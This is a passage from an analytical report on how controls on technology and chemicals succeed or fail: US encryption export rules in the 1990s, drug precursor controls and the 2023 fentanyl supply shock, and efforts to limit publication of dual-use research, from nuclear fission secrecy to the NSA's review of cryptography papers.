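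A more basic limitation is that the survey counted products rather than users, so a program with a dozen customers added as much to the total as one with ten million. The survey is therefore strong evidence that followers existed but weak evidence that customers had switched to them.

The best evidence of switching comes from Brokat, a German company. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat, founded four years earlier, had captured half of the European Internet banking market. It started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in the American browsers from Netscape and Microsoft. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls seem to have cost American firms sales of other banking software too. The committee's figure does not show how many banks would have chosen Brokat anyway. Banks are also unusual customers, because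 they know they need strong encryption and can pay someone to supply it.

Some foreign firms made money by strengthening the encryption of American products. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program for people whose browsers had only 40-bit encryption. It passed their web traffic through separate software with 128-bit keys, so they could keep using an American browser without being limited to its weaker encryption.

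Foreign governments could have prevented much of this by copying the American rules, and for a while it looked as if they might. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Several members had previously allowed such software to be exported freely. Then details emerged of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and many Europeans concluded that its purpose was commercial espionage. Diffie and Landau say this turned European governments against the American policy, because they now wanted encryption to protect themselves from the United States. In June 2000 the European Union announced an end to controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners.

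An earlier government study had found much less switching. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished it in 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. They collected information through 31 embassies, and NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign products. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce official in charge of export controls, summarised the results for the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. He reported that the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, came from the United States, and that the controls had so far had a "minimal" effect on their makers. Customers chose a spreadsheet for its spreadsheet functions and paid little attention to its encryption. But makers of specialised security software faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel.

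This study had its own weaknesses. Only 36 of about 200 companies answered its questionnaire, and the NSA was evaluating a policy it had helped to run. According to a press release that Hoffman and colleagues quote, the study also found that the controls "may have discouraged" American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Hoffman and colleagues counted what a buyer could find in 1999, while the government looked at what most people were buying around 1995. The view that export controls were futile was largely right for banks and security-conscious companies by the late 1990s, since strong foreign products existed and some of these buyers found them. It was a poor description of someone who bought a word processor in 1995 and used whatever encryption came with it.

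### Delay as the real aim

If officials mainly wanted to keep strong encryption out of everyday software, then they intended to discourage American firms. In *Doomed to Repeat History*, a history from an institute that campaigns for strong encryption, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) say the government had a strong incentive to use the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Diffie and Landau argue that officials realised early on that they could not control research but could still control deployment, including at home. Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

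They give three reasons why an export rule could restrict Americans. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Security has to be designed into a program from the start, because adding it later works badly. Selling a stronger version at home costs extra and shows foreign customers that theirs is weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

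The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the policy in 1996 at the request of Congress. Its expert panel included many former officials, and 13 of its 16 members received security clearances. The panel concluded that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and would on balance be a good thing. It nevertheless recommended relaxing export controls progressively rather than abolishing them, to allow a "judicious transition" to broad use. This advice makes little sense unless controls can be useful for slowing the spread of a technology, even when they can't prevent it permanently.

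Diffie and Landau judge that the policy prevented widespread deployment of encryption for forty of its fifty years. They worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and disliked the controls, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the policy's success. But their estimate probably gives the controls too much credit, because low demand would have limited deployment anyway. By their own account, encryption was almost entirely a military technology after the Second World War, and few civilians wanted it before computers began communicating with one another.

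The 1990s are a better test because there was demand by then. Reinsch told the Senate that most general-purpose programs could be exported without prior approval because their makers had deliberately limited keys to 40 bits or less. *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) acknowledged that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the market's growth. The controls therefore probably did delay routine strong encryption, perhaps by several years. The exact delay is unknown because nobody can say how soon software companies would have added strong encryption without the controls. In 1995 encryption software was still only 1 to 3% of the software market.

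It is hard to tell from public documents whether the government used the time well. Jarvis and Martin point to BULLRUN, a secret NSA programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agency used it to break or weaken common Internet encryption, partly by influencing the design of commercial products. A British intelligence document from 2010 dates the effort to "the past decade", which would put its start around the time the export limits fell. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have put more money into covert methods after it lost the public argument. If so, the agency found another way to read some encrypted traffic, but it began late and made ordinary users less secure.

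In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank opposed to the export controls, projected that they would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range wide enough to show how uncertain the estimate was. Some of the weak ciphers that companies had built for export were still putting web users at risk in 2015.

### Why the policy ended

Foreign supply cannot fully explain why the government relaxed the controls, although it is the explanation that best fits the futility view. The Software Publishers Association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products in June 1993, more than six years before the change, and Clinton's 1996 order expressly set foreign availability aside. Some other factor must have made those products more important later.

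Electronic commerce is the most likely explanation. People who had never thought about encryption needed it once they began to bank and shop online. By 1998 the government's advisory committee was calling encryption "a checklist item" for business customers, who would not buy software without it. Foreign products could now cost American companies large sales, whereas in 1995 such products had mostly taken customers from specialised security firms.

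Industry lobbied the government with this argument. Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought industry's objections had mattered most. Reinsch told them that officials wanted foreigners to buy an American product, which the government could learn about, rather than an Israeli, Russian or French one it knew nothing about. The interviews are limited evidence here because they took place more than twenty years after the events and concerned the end of key recovery, which Jarvis and Martin place in late 1997, not the export rules of 2000.

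The industry argued that foreigners would refuse to buy American products with key recovery. Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether this was true, and that nobody would have trusted a market study by the NSA. So a prediction that nobody had properly tested helped to end the policy.

The courts may have had more to do with the change in export rules than with the end of key recovery. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, recalled that briefings for senior officials never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key recovery. Only one interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, called the rulings the main cause. But the government had already lost its appeal against Bernstein when Vice President Al Gore announced the end of most export limits on 16 September 1999. Diffie and Landau say the government feared that the Supreme Court would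 strike down controls on source code altogether.

Congress was also pressing for change. A bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives, and had passed through five committees, though two of them had rewritten it to be much stricter. By acting first, the White House kept the power to change the rules later, which a new law might have taken away. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, and that the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption built in. Demand from electronic commerce and pressure from industry probably made some relaxation unavoidable. The lawsuit and the bill help to explain why it came in the autumn of 1999.

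Diffie and Landau also credit the growth of open-source software, a less visible change. If an American operating system was exported without encryption but with its source code, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves. The controls rested on the assumption that software came as a finished package from a company the government could hold responsible, which was becoming less true.

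### The controls that remain

The United States never abolished its controls on encryption. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists three surviving elements: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". This is still broadly the approach. Encryption remains on the Commerce Department's control list, but key length no longer prevents the export of ordinary consumer software.

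These elements rely more on information than on refusing licences. In fiscal year 2000 the Commerce Department processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption and refused nine, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. The department still considered the controls effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. But it was judging its own work, and the low number of refusals is hard to interpret, since exporters may not have applied when they expected a refusal. The department also conceded that the controls were easier to enforce on companies' proprietary software than on open-source programs, which anyone could send over the Internet.

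## Controls on drug precursor chemicals and the move to other sources

PGP users could copy the software for free, but an illicit drug laboratory needs fresh ingredients for every batch. Many of these ingredients come from firms that make them for lawful purposes, so governments can try to cut off the supply even when they can't find the laboratory.

A precursor, strictly defined, is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Ephedrine, an ingredient of some cold and asthma medicines, is a precursor of methamphetamine. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) distinguishes precursors from essential chemicals, which a producer needs but which don't end up in the drug. Laws generally cover both, and "precursor" here means either.

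Methamphetamine producers divert their ingredients from the pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where these are cheap and plentiful because they have many legal uses (Petruželka and Barták, 2020, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*). Regulators control the lawful firms in these industries because they are easier to police than hidden laboratories, which can move overnight. A wholesaler, for example, has an address, a licence to lose and a record of who bought what. In this case, the leading producers are the lawful makers and traders of the ingredients, and the followers are the suppliers the laboratories turn to next.

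### Two decades of controls

Congress passed the first of the main US laws in 1988, and from 1989 wholesalers had to keep records of their sales of listed chemicals and show them to investigators. The law exempted some ephedrine medicines, which left traffickers an obvious alternative. A second law removed that exemption in 1995 and allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. A third, in 1996 and 1997, extended the controls to medicines that combined a precursor with other ingredients.

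Congress then turned to pharmacies, limiting retail purchases in a 2000 law. Many states added restrictions from 2004, and the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 set purchase limits and storage rules and required sellers to record customers' details. These laws made it harder to produce small amounts at home. Large producers had never depended on local pharmacies, and Americans were using more and more methamphetamine from Mexico.

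Mexico limited imports of pseudoephedrine, a close relative of ephedrine, in 2005. It restricted distribution in 2006, required prescriptions in 2007 and banned the chemical in 2008. Traffickers found other suppliers and switched to methods that did not need pseudoephedrine.

Drug producers have since begun starting from chemicals one step further back in the manufacturing process. Giommoni and colleagues describe pre-precursors, which are chemicals for making precursors, and designer precursors, which chemists create specifically to fall outside the law. Designer precursors often have no legitimate use. In those cases, regulators have no lawful trade to supervise and no firms keeping the records on which the whole approach depends.

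### What the shortages did

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors then reaching American methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the closure to measure the effects of a sudden shortage. They knew when the shortage began and what caused it, which researchers studying illegal markets seldom know.

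The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Hospital admissions for cocaine and heroin did not change, so a general decline in drug use cannot explain these declines. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

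The market recovered quickly. According to Giommoni and colleagues, the price rise lasted only four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to their old levels within 18 months. For part of that time, buyers may have paid the usual price for a much weaker drug.

James Cunningham and his co-authors studied many of the other controls. They mostly used interrupted time series, a method that extends the trend from before a rule and measures how far later figures depart from it. Their estimates for methamphetamine, which Giommoni and colleagues collect alongside Dobkin and Nicosia's, show how much the effects varied in size and duration.

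| Control | Measured fall | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US wholesale records, 1989 | Arrests in California, 44% | Up to three years |
| Closure of two US suppliers, 1995 | Hospital admissions in California, 50% | Less than 18 months |
| US controls on combined medicines, 1997 | Hospital admissions in California, 53% | Admissions began rising again after a year |
| Mexican limits, November 2005 | Treatment admissions in Mexico, 12% | One year |
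| Closure of a Mexican drug company, 2007 | Treatment admissions in Mexico, 56% | Until 2008 |
| Mexican ban, 2008 | Treatment admissions in Mexico, 15% | At least until the data ended in 2009 |

The 12% estimate is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone because admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol in Mexico did not change. But the effect was small and may have been local. Voluntary admissions in Texas fell by about as much, whereas surveys across the United States found no significant change in how many people used methamphetamine.

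Closing a single company in 2007 had a much larger effect than either the limits or the ban. That makes sense if most diverted chemicals passed through one or two firms, as they apparently did in the United States in 1995. But a government can't count on repeating the success, since traffickers who have lost one big supplier have good reason to use several. The earlier limits may have helped too, by leaving Mexican producers with fewer alternatives when the company closed.

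Purity followed the same pattern over a longer period. After the 1989 law, the average purity of methamphetamine in the United States fell by about 17 percentage points. It began to rise again after three years and passed 80% of its earlier level within five. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* says that the controls of the 2000s were also followed by a substantial increase in the drug's availability, potency and use. The controls failed if their aim was to deny Americans methamphetamine permanently.

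### The Cardiff review

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls and company closures in five countries. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The ones they judged effective were five of the ten wholesale controls, seven of the 25 retail controls and both company closures.

Even successful retail controls often had narrow effects. One study of state pharmacy laws found that police seized 36% fewer laboratories afterwards, but that price, consumption and arrests did not change. The laws apparently closed home laboratories without making the drug scarcer, though that may still have been worth doing for the people who lived nearby.

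The count of 14 successes may also be slightly too high, because the review counts the US law of 1995 and the closure of the two suppliers that spring separately. They happened at almost the same time, the law strengthened the DEA's power to close suppliers, and the estimated falls in Californian hospital admissions are nearly identical (48% and 50%). The two estimates probably measure largely the same event. Cunningham's team produced at least ten of the 26 studies, so the evidence comes from fewer than 26 independent sources.

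The longest-lasting effect in the review concerns cocaine. In 2006 the United States regulated a chemical that traffickers could substitute for one it already controlled. Past-year cocaine use then fell by 32%, with little or no recovery for at least seven years. Jonathan Caulkins, an expert on drug markets, called such findings "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues suggest looking for similar declines in other countries. The whole world gets its cocaine from South America, so if the rule disrupted production there, its effects should appear elsewhere too.

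None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that now causes most American overdose deaths.

### Full displacement, partial displacement and delay

These cases show three ways a market can respond to a control. Under full displacement, another source replaces everything the control removed, almost immediately and at about the same price. Under partial displacement, the new source replaces only some of it or costs more. Under delay, supply recovers completely, but only after months or years. The effects can combine, as when a shortage ends but the new supplier remains more expensive.

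The Czech Republic comes close to full displacement. Petruželka and Barták found that its tighter 2009 controls reduced neither arrests nor non-fatal poisonings, and they suggest that organised groups bought precursors in neighbouring countries with weaker rules. Traffickers found the new suppliers, so drug users did not have to look for one themselves, unlike the casual users in the model of switching.

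Freylejer and Orr, in a 2023 study that the Cardiff review covers, found partial displacement in the United States. Pharmacy restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine at home by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% near the border, which offset 62% to 83% of the price increase the restrictions would have caused. The remaining increase was easy to miss, which may be why other researchers found no change in price.

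A simple sum shows why the distinction matters. Let $D_0$ be the number of people a drug would kill each month without the control and $D_t$ the number it kills in month $t$. The number of deaths avoided over $T$ months is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_0 - D_t)$$

If displacement is full, $L$ stays at zero. If it is partial, $L$ keeps growing for as long as the new supply is scarcer or more expensive. If displacement is delayed, $L$ grows during the shortage and then stops growing.

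Suppose a drug kills 1,000 people a month. A shortage cuts that to 500 for six months and to 750 for the next twelve. Supply then recovers, and deaths return to 1,000 a month. The shortage prevents 3,000 deaths in the first six months and 3,000 in the following year, or 6,000 in all.

Those 6,000 people could still die of an overdose later. If each still has a 5% chance of doing so every year, about 4,600 will have avoided an overdose death after five years. The end of a shortage is also dangerous, because users accustomed to weak drugs may take too much of a strong one. If deaths rose to 1,200 a month for six months when supply returned, the number avoided would fall from 6,000 to 4,800. A temporary shortage can therefore save many lives, but counting only the deaths avoided while it lasts overstates its benefit.

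### The fentanyl shortage of 2023

Fentanyl production had already moved once in response to a control. After China restricted fentanyl and related substances during President Trump's first term, Mexican criminal groups began making the drug themselves with precursors from Chinese companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026).

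*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence so far that a shortage of ingredients can reduce fentanyl deaths. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. Vangelov and colleagues argue that a major disruption of the trade, possibly tied to Chinese government action, explains much of the decline.

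Official calendar-year figures differ slightly but show a similar fall. Deaths fell 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, as Liu (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives. The figure of 76,000 is probably the highest total for any 12 months.

Vangelov and colleagues could not observe traffickers' stocks directly, so they looked for indirect signs of a shortage. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes their data. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder peaked at about 25% in early 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures peaked in the first half of 2023 and was 37% lower in the second half of 2024. Reddit users began complaining of a "drought" in July 2023, and the researchers read the posts to make sure that they were about fentanyl. Moderators banned such posts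 for a time, and complaints surged again when the ban ended in mid-2024.

Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, as did hospital admissions and emergency calls. Most American fentanyl arrives ready-made from Mexico, but Canadian traffickers generally import precursors and make the drug in Canada, so a crackdown on the Mexican border or a war between cartels should have had little effect there. Canadian laboratories found dealers replacing fentanyl with chemically related drugs, which often happens when the main drug runs short. Producers in Mexico and Canada both get precursors from China, so a problem with Chinese supply could explain the declines in both the United States and Canada.

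The comparison is useful but doesn't prove the point, because something else the two countries shared, such as a change in how people used drugs, could have produced the same pattern. Vangelov and colleagues considered the end of the pandemic as an explanation and concluded that its timing did not fit.

### Doubts about China's role

President Biden and Xi Jinping announced their agreement on drug enforcement at a summit in November 2023, several months after deaths had started to fall, which weakens the case that Chinese policy caused the decline. But Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the Science paper, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that China may have begun its crackdown before the announcement. A former member of the National Security Council's deputies committee, writing for Carnegie India (2026), also says that months of quiet diplomacy preceded the summit.

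Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution is sceptical, noting that relations between the two governments were tense when deaths began to fall and that Beijing would have wanted to publicise any enforcement. The Chinese embassy says that, from October 2023 onwards, 286 companies were closed and more than 500 were forced to delete information about chemical sales. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told the newspaper that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still not much trouble.

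In its 2025 assessment, the DEA reported that many fentanyl producers in Mexico were struggling to obtain key precursors and that purity had declined throughout 2024. This evidence is consistent with a shortage of ingredients and makes Chinese enforcement a plausible cause of the later fall, but it does not show what happened in the summer of 2023, when the fall began.

### Other explanations for the decline

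The decline also began at different times in different places. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates had peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states, and as early as 2020 in eight of them. A single shock in 2023 can't have started those declines. But deaths slowed most sharply in 2024 in every region, so a national shortage could still have accelerated declines that had begun for other reasons.

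Filter objects that lower purity doesn't necessarily mean lower supply, since dealers may sell just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. That is a fair objection to calling the change a drought, but it matters less for whether lives were saved, because a weaker bag is usually less likely to kill. Diluting fentanyl is also an obvious way for dealers to stretch a scarce supply. The data have two more serious problems. Reddit users don't represent all fentanyl users, and average purity can change when the police seize a different mix of wholesale and retail drugs.

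A post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises a different explanation from Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal. They had earlier shown that American overdose deaths followed a smooth exponential curve for decades. They think the pandemic pushed deaths above that curve, and that part of the recent decline is a return to it. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at highest risk a few years early, leaving fewer to die afterwards. They don't rule out a supply shock as one of several causes.

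Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this idea in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*. They fitted the curve to deaths from 1979 to 2016 and extended it to 2024. The actual rate that year was 23.7 deaths per 100,000 people, just below the curve's lower bound of 24.1. But Dasgupta puts the annual rate at 19.5 by April 2026, while an exponential curve would have kept rising. A return to trend therefore seems less and less able to explain the fall on its own. Early deaths among the people most at risk could still account for some of the difference.

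According to *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026), better treatment and emergency care don't explain a fall of this size either. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without prescription in the United States in 2023. Canada had done so in 2016, yet its deaths fell at about the same time as US deaths. The US government also made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, but the number of patients receiving it hardly changed.

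Midgette and Reuter consider changes in the drugs themselves a more promising explanation for the decline in deaths. Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe skin wounds, and 46 of 52 people in one set of interviews said they had used less, changed how they took the drug or stopped. Xylazine also spread roughly from east to west, like the decline in deaths. Overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year, so whatever changed was specific to the fentanyl market. Reuter co-wrote the Science paper, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he and Midgette still call the decline largely a puzzle.

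A supply disruption probably contributed substantially to the decline, especially in 2024, because purity, seizures, users' complaints and the Canadian figures all suggest this. China's part in the disruption is much less certain, and crediting precursor controls with the whole decline would be a mistake.

### Since 2024

The decline in overdose deaths has lasted longer than most earlier disruptions would suggest. Dasgupta estimates that 66,937 people died of overdoses of all kinds in the year to April 2026, 40.5% fewer than at the peak in 2023. By November 2026, deaths had been falling for at least 39 months, according to WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). However, Jennings's *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (2026) reports that deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026, while the national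 total fell by 12%.

In the Cardiff review, most methamphetamine shortages lasted between four months and two years. Fentanyl producers may be finding Chinese suppliers unusually hard to replace, or other causes may have kept deaths falling after the shortage eased. According to War on the Rocks, Trump and Xi reached a further agreement on 30 October 2025 to restrict fentanyl-related exports, which makes these two explanations harder to tell apart.

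Drug producers could still undo some of the gain by switching to other suppliers or other drugs. Cato points out that precursors also come from India and Myanmar, and that nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, require different ingredients. Switching to nitazenes would be similar to switching to another precursor, except that users would also face an unfamiliar drug. Governments would have to look for hidden sources after the lawful ones had complied, as they did with illegal production of CFC-11.

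Vangelov, a University of Maryland researcher, argues that the shortage was worthwhile even if producers find new sources. He says in Maryland Today's *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* that tens of thousands of people are alive because of it. That number depends on how much of the decline in deaths the shortage caused, but the reasoning is sound, because a later recovery in supply does not undo the earlier reduction in deaths.

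The United States may be slow to notice such a recovery. Midgette and Reuter explain that the DEA gave researchers detailed records of drug prices and purity from about 1981 until 2017, then replaced them with a simpler public version of limited use. The detailed records would make it easier to tell a shortage from a change in users' habits, and to warn health services earlier when stronger drugs return.

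## Voluntary and legal limits on publishing dual-use research

Limits on dangerous research have to work before publication because a published result, unlike a drug ingredient, is not used up. These limits have often depended on the scientists themselves.

### Norms, funding conditions and bans

Under a norm, researchers withhold work because their colleagues expect it. A norm can reach people in any country, whoever pays them, but nobody can punish a group that publishes anyway, and one such publication may make everyone else's silence pointless. A funding condition binds whoever takes the money, and a group that refuses to comply loses the grant but can carry on if it finds another sponsor. A legal ban binds everyone within a government's jurisdiction, under threat of a fine or prison, but does not bind laboratories abroad.

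Norms are especially sensitive to numbers. Suppose that $n$ groups can each discover something and that each keeps quiet with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is

$$P = q^n$$

If each group independently has a probability $q$ of 0.95 of keeping the secret, two groups both keep it 90% of the time, and twenty groups all keep it only 36% of the time. In practice, each group's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and this dependence did a lot of damage in 1939.

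### The fission campaign of 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, started thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces Szilard's efforts to keep such work from dangerous governments. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share sensitive results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found secrecy alien to science.

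News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris that he might later cable a proposal to stop publication. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

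The Columbia group had just found the same thing, and German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi, outnumbered by Szilard and Edward Teller, agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

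Joliot refused to join the pact. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official American history, attributes his refusal to the publication of one letter, but Weart finds several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team would need discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. An American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

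Only one other group, at Columbia, was then doing a similar experiment, but the French assumed that physicists everywhere were hard at work on the question. They therefore believed secrecy was futile, and by acting on that belief they helped to make it futile.

In April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

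Szilard tried again after war broke out. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on reactor design and asked the journal not to print it. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, which made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi agreed.

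German scientists measured carbon for themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is warranted, because the secret mattered only as long as the Germans failed to correct their own mistake.

In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these personal appeals into a procedure. As a new member of a National Research Council committee, he wrote to journal editors proposing that his subcommittee see every paper on fission before publication. Physicists reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the others. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission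 research, without government participation.

Szilard had tried much the same idea a year earlier and failed. Breit had better access to editors, but the war probably made more difference. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months before. When Lawrence said this, the German army was pursuing what was left of the French army.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

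After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' norm with a ban. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created. This applied even to private citizens who had never worked for the government.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on publicly available sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that the judge rejected a free-speech challenge to this use of the Act.

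The court order against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. It bound the magazine but did not stop other people from doing the same research, and a newspaper in Madison then printed a letter containing similar information. The government asked the court to lift the order, and the magazine published the article.

The injunction failed to keep the information secret, but that is weak evidence about whether a ban would work on information that nobody can piece together from a library. The law itself survived when an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the government may suppress an idea that a private person works out from public material.

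### The NSA and the cryptographers

The National Security Agency had less legal power over cryptography than the government had over bomb designs, but it was involved in all three kinds of limits on publishing in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

A legal threat came first, in July 1977, when an NSA employee who gave only his home address warned an engineering society that a conference on encryption might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, says that professors presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' legal backing. The conference went ahead, and the government took no action. The NSA said that the employee had acted on his own. Pierce reports that in 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memorandum that using the export rules to restrain private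 researchers' ideas was unconstitutional. Bernstein won his first ruling almost two decades later.

Patent law provided a firmer ban. If a defence agency asks for a secrecy order, the Patent Office must forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. A report to the U.S. Congress found that the number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and that a declared national emergency let them continue without review until 1979. In January 1987 the Army obtained an order covering a method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Its three Israeli inventors had lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States the previous summer. Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that American colleagues telephoned the NSA, which seems to have intervened, and the order was lifted within two days. The Army's evaluators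 had not known that the work was foreign or already public.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, approved a grant in December 1980 that required the researcher, Leonard Adleman, to report any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it. Adleman had declined direct funding from the NSA because he feared that it would classify his results. MIT objected to the wording of the grant condition when Ronald Rivest, one of its cryptographers, was due to receive a grant, and negotiated a version it could accept.

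The norm began in 1981, when a committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed that authors send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could request changes, deletions or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply, but the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had already warned academics that he might ask for a new law if they could not reach an agreement.

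Later figures suggest that many cryptographers cooperated with the review system, although Pierce, writing in 1984, says that it failed because researchers largely ignored it. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers submitted by 1982 and Landau counts 35, and both say that the NSA raised concerns about only two. By January 1988, according to Landau, the total had passed 500. That is a large number for about seven years, even allowing for the field's growth, because cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year when the review began.

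The NSA asked for changes in what it called "a small number" of the 500 papers, and at least one researcher decided not to publish. An NSA spokeswoman said in 1989 that the agency approved about 93% of submissions.

In 1989 a paper on encryption was published against the NSA's wishes. Ralph Merkle, one of the students at the 1977 conference, had written it at Xerox and described a fast, inexpensive method. Xerox said that the NSA had asked it not to publish. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Gilmore (1989) claimed in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that the agency had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox denied giving in to pressure, and the NSA said that it had no record of reviewing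 the paper. The agency could do little about Gilmore, who sold it nothing and had broken no criminal law.

It is unclear when the review ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council said in 1996 that the review was still in effect, that the NSA had requested few changes, and that there was no apparent long-term discouragement of research. Both accounts could be right if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

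### The H5N1 papers

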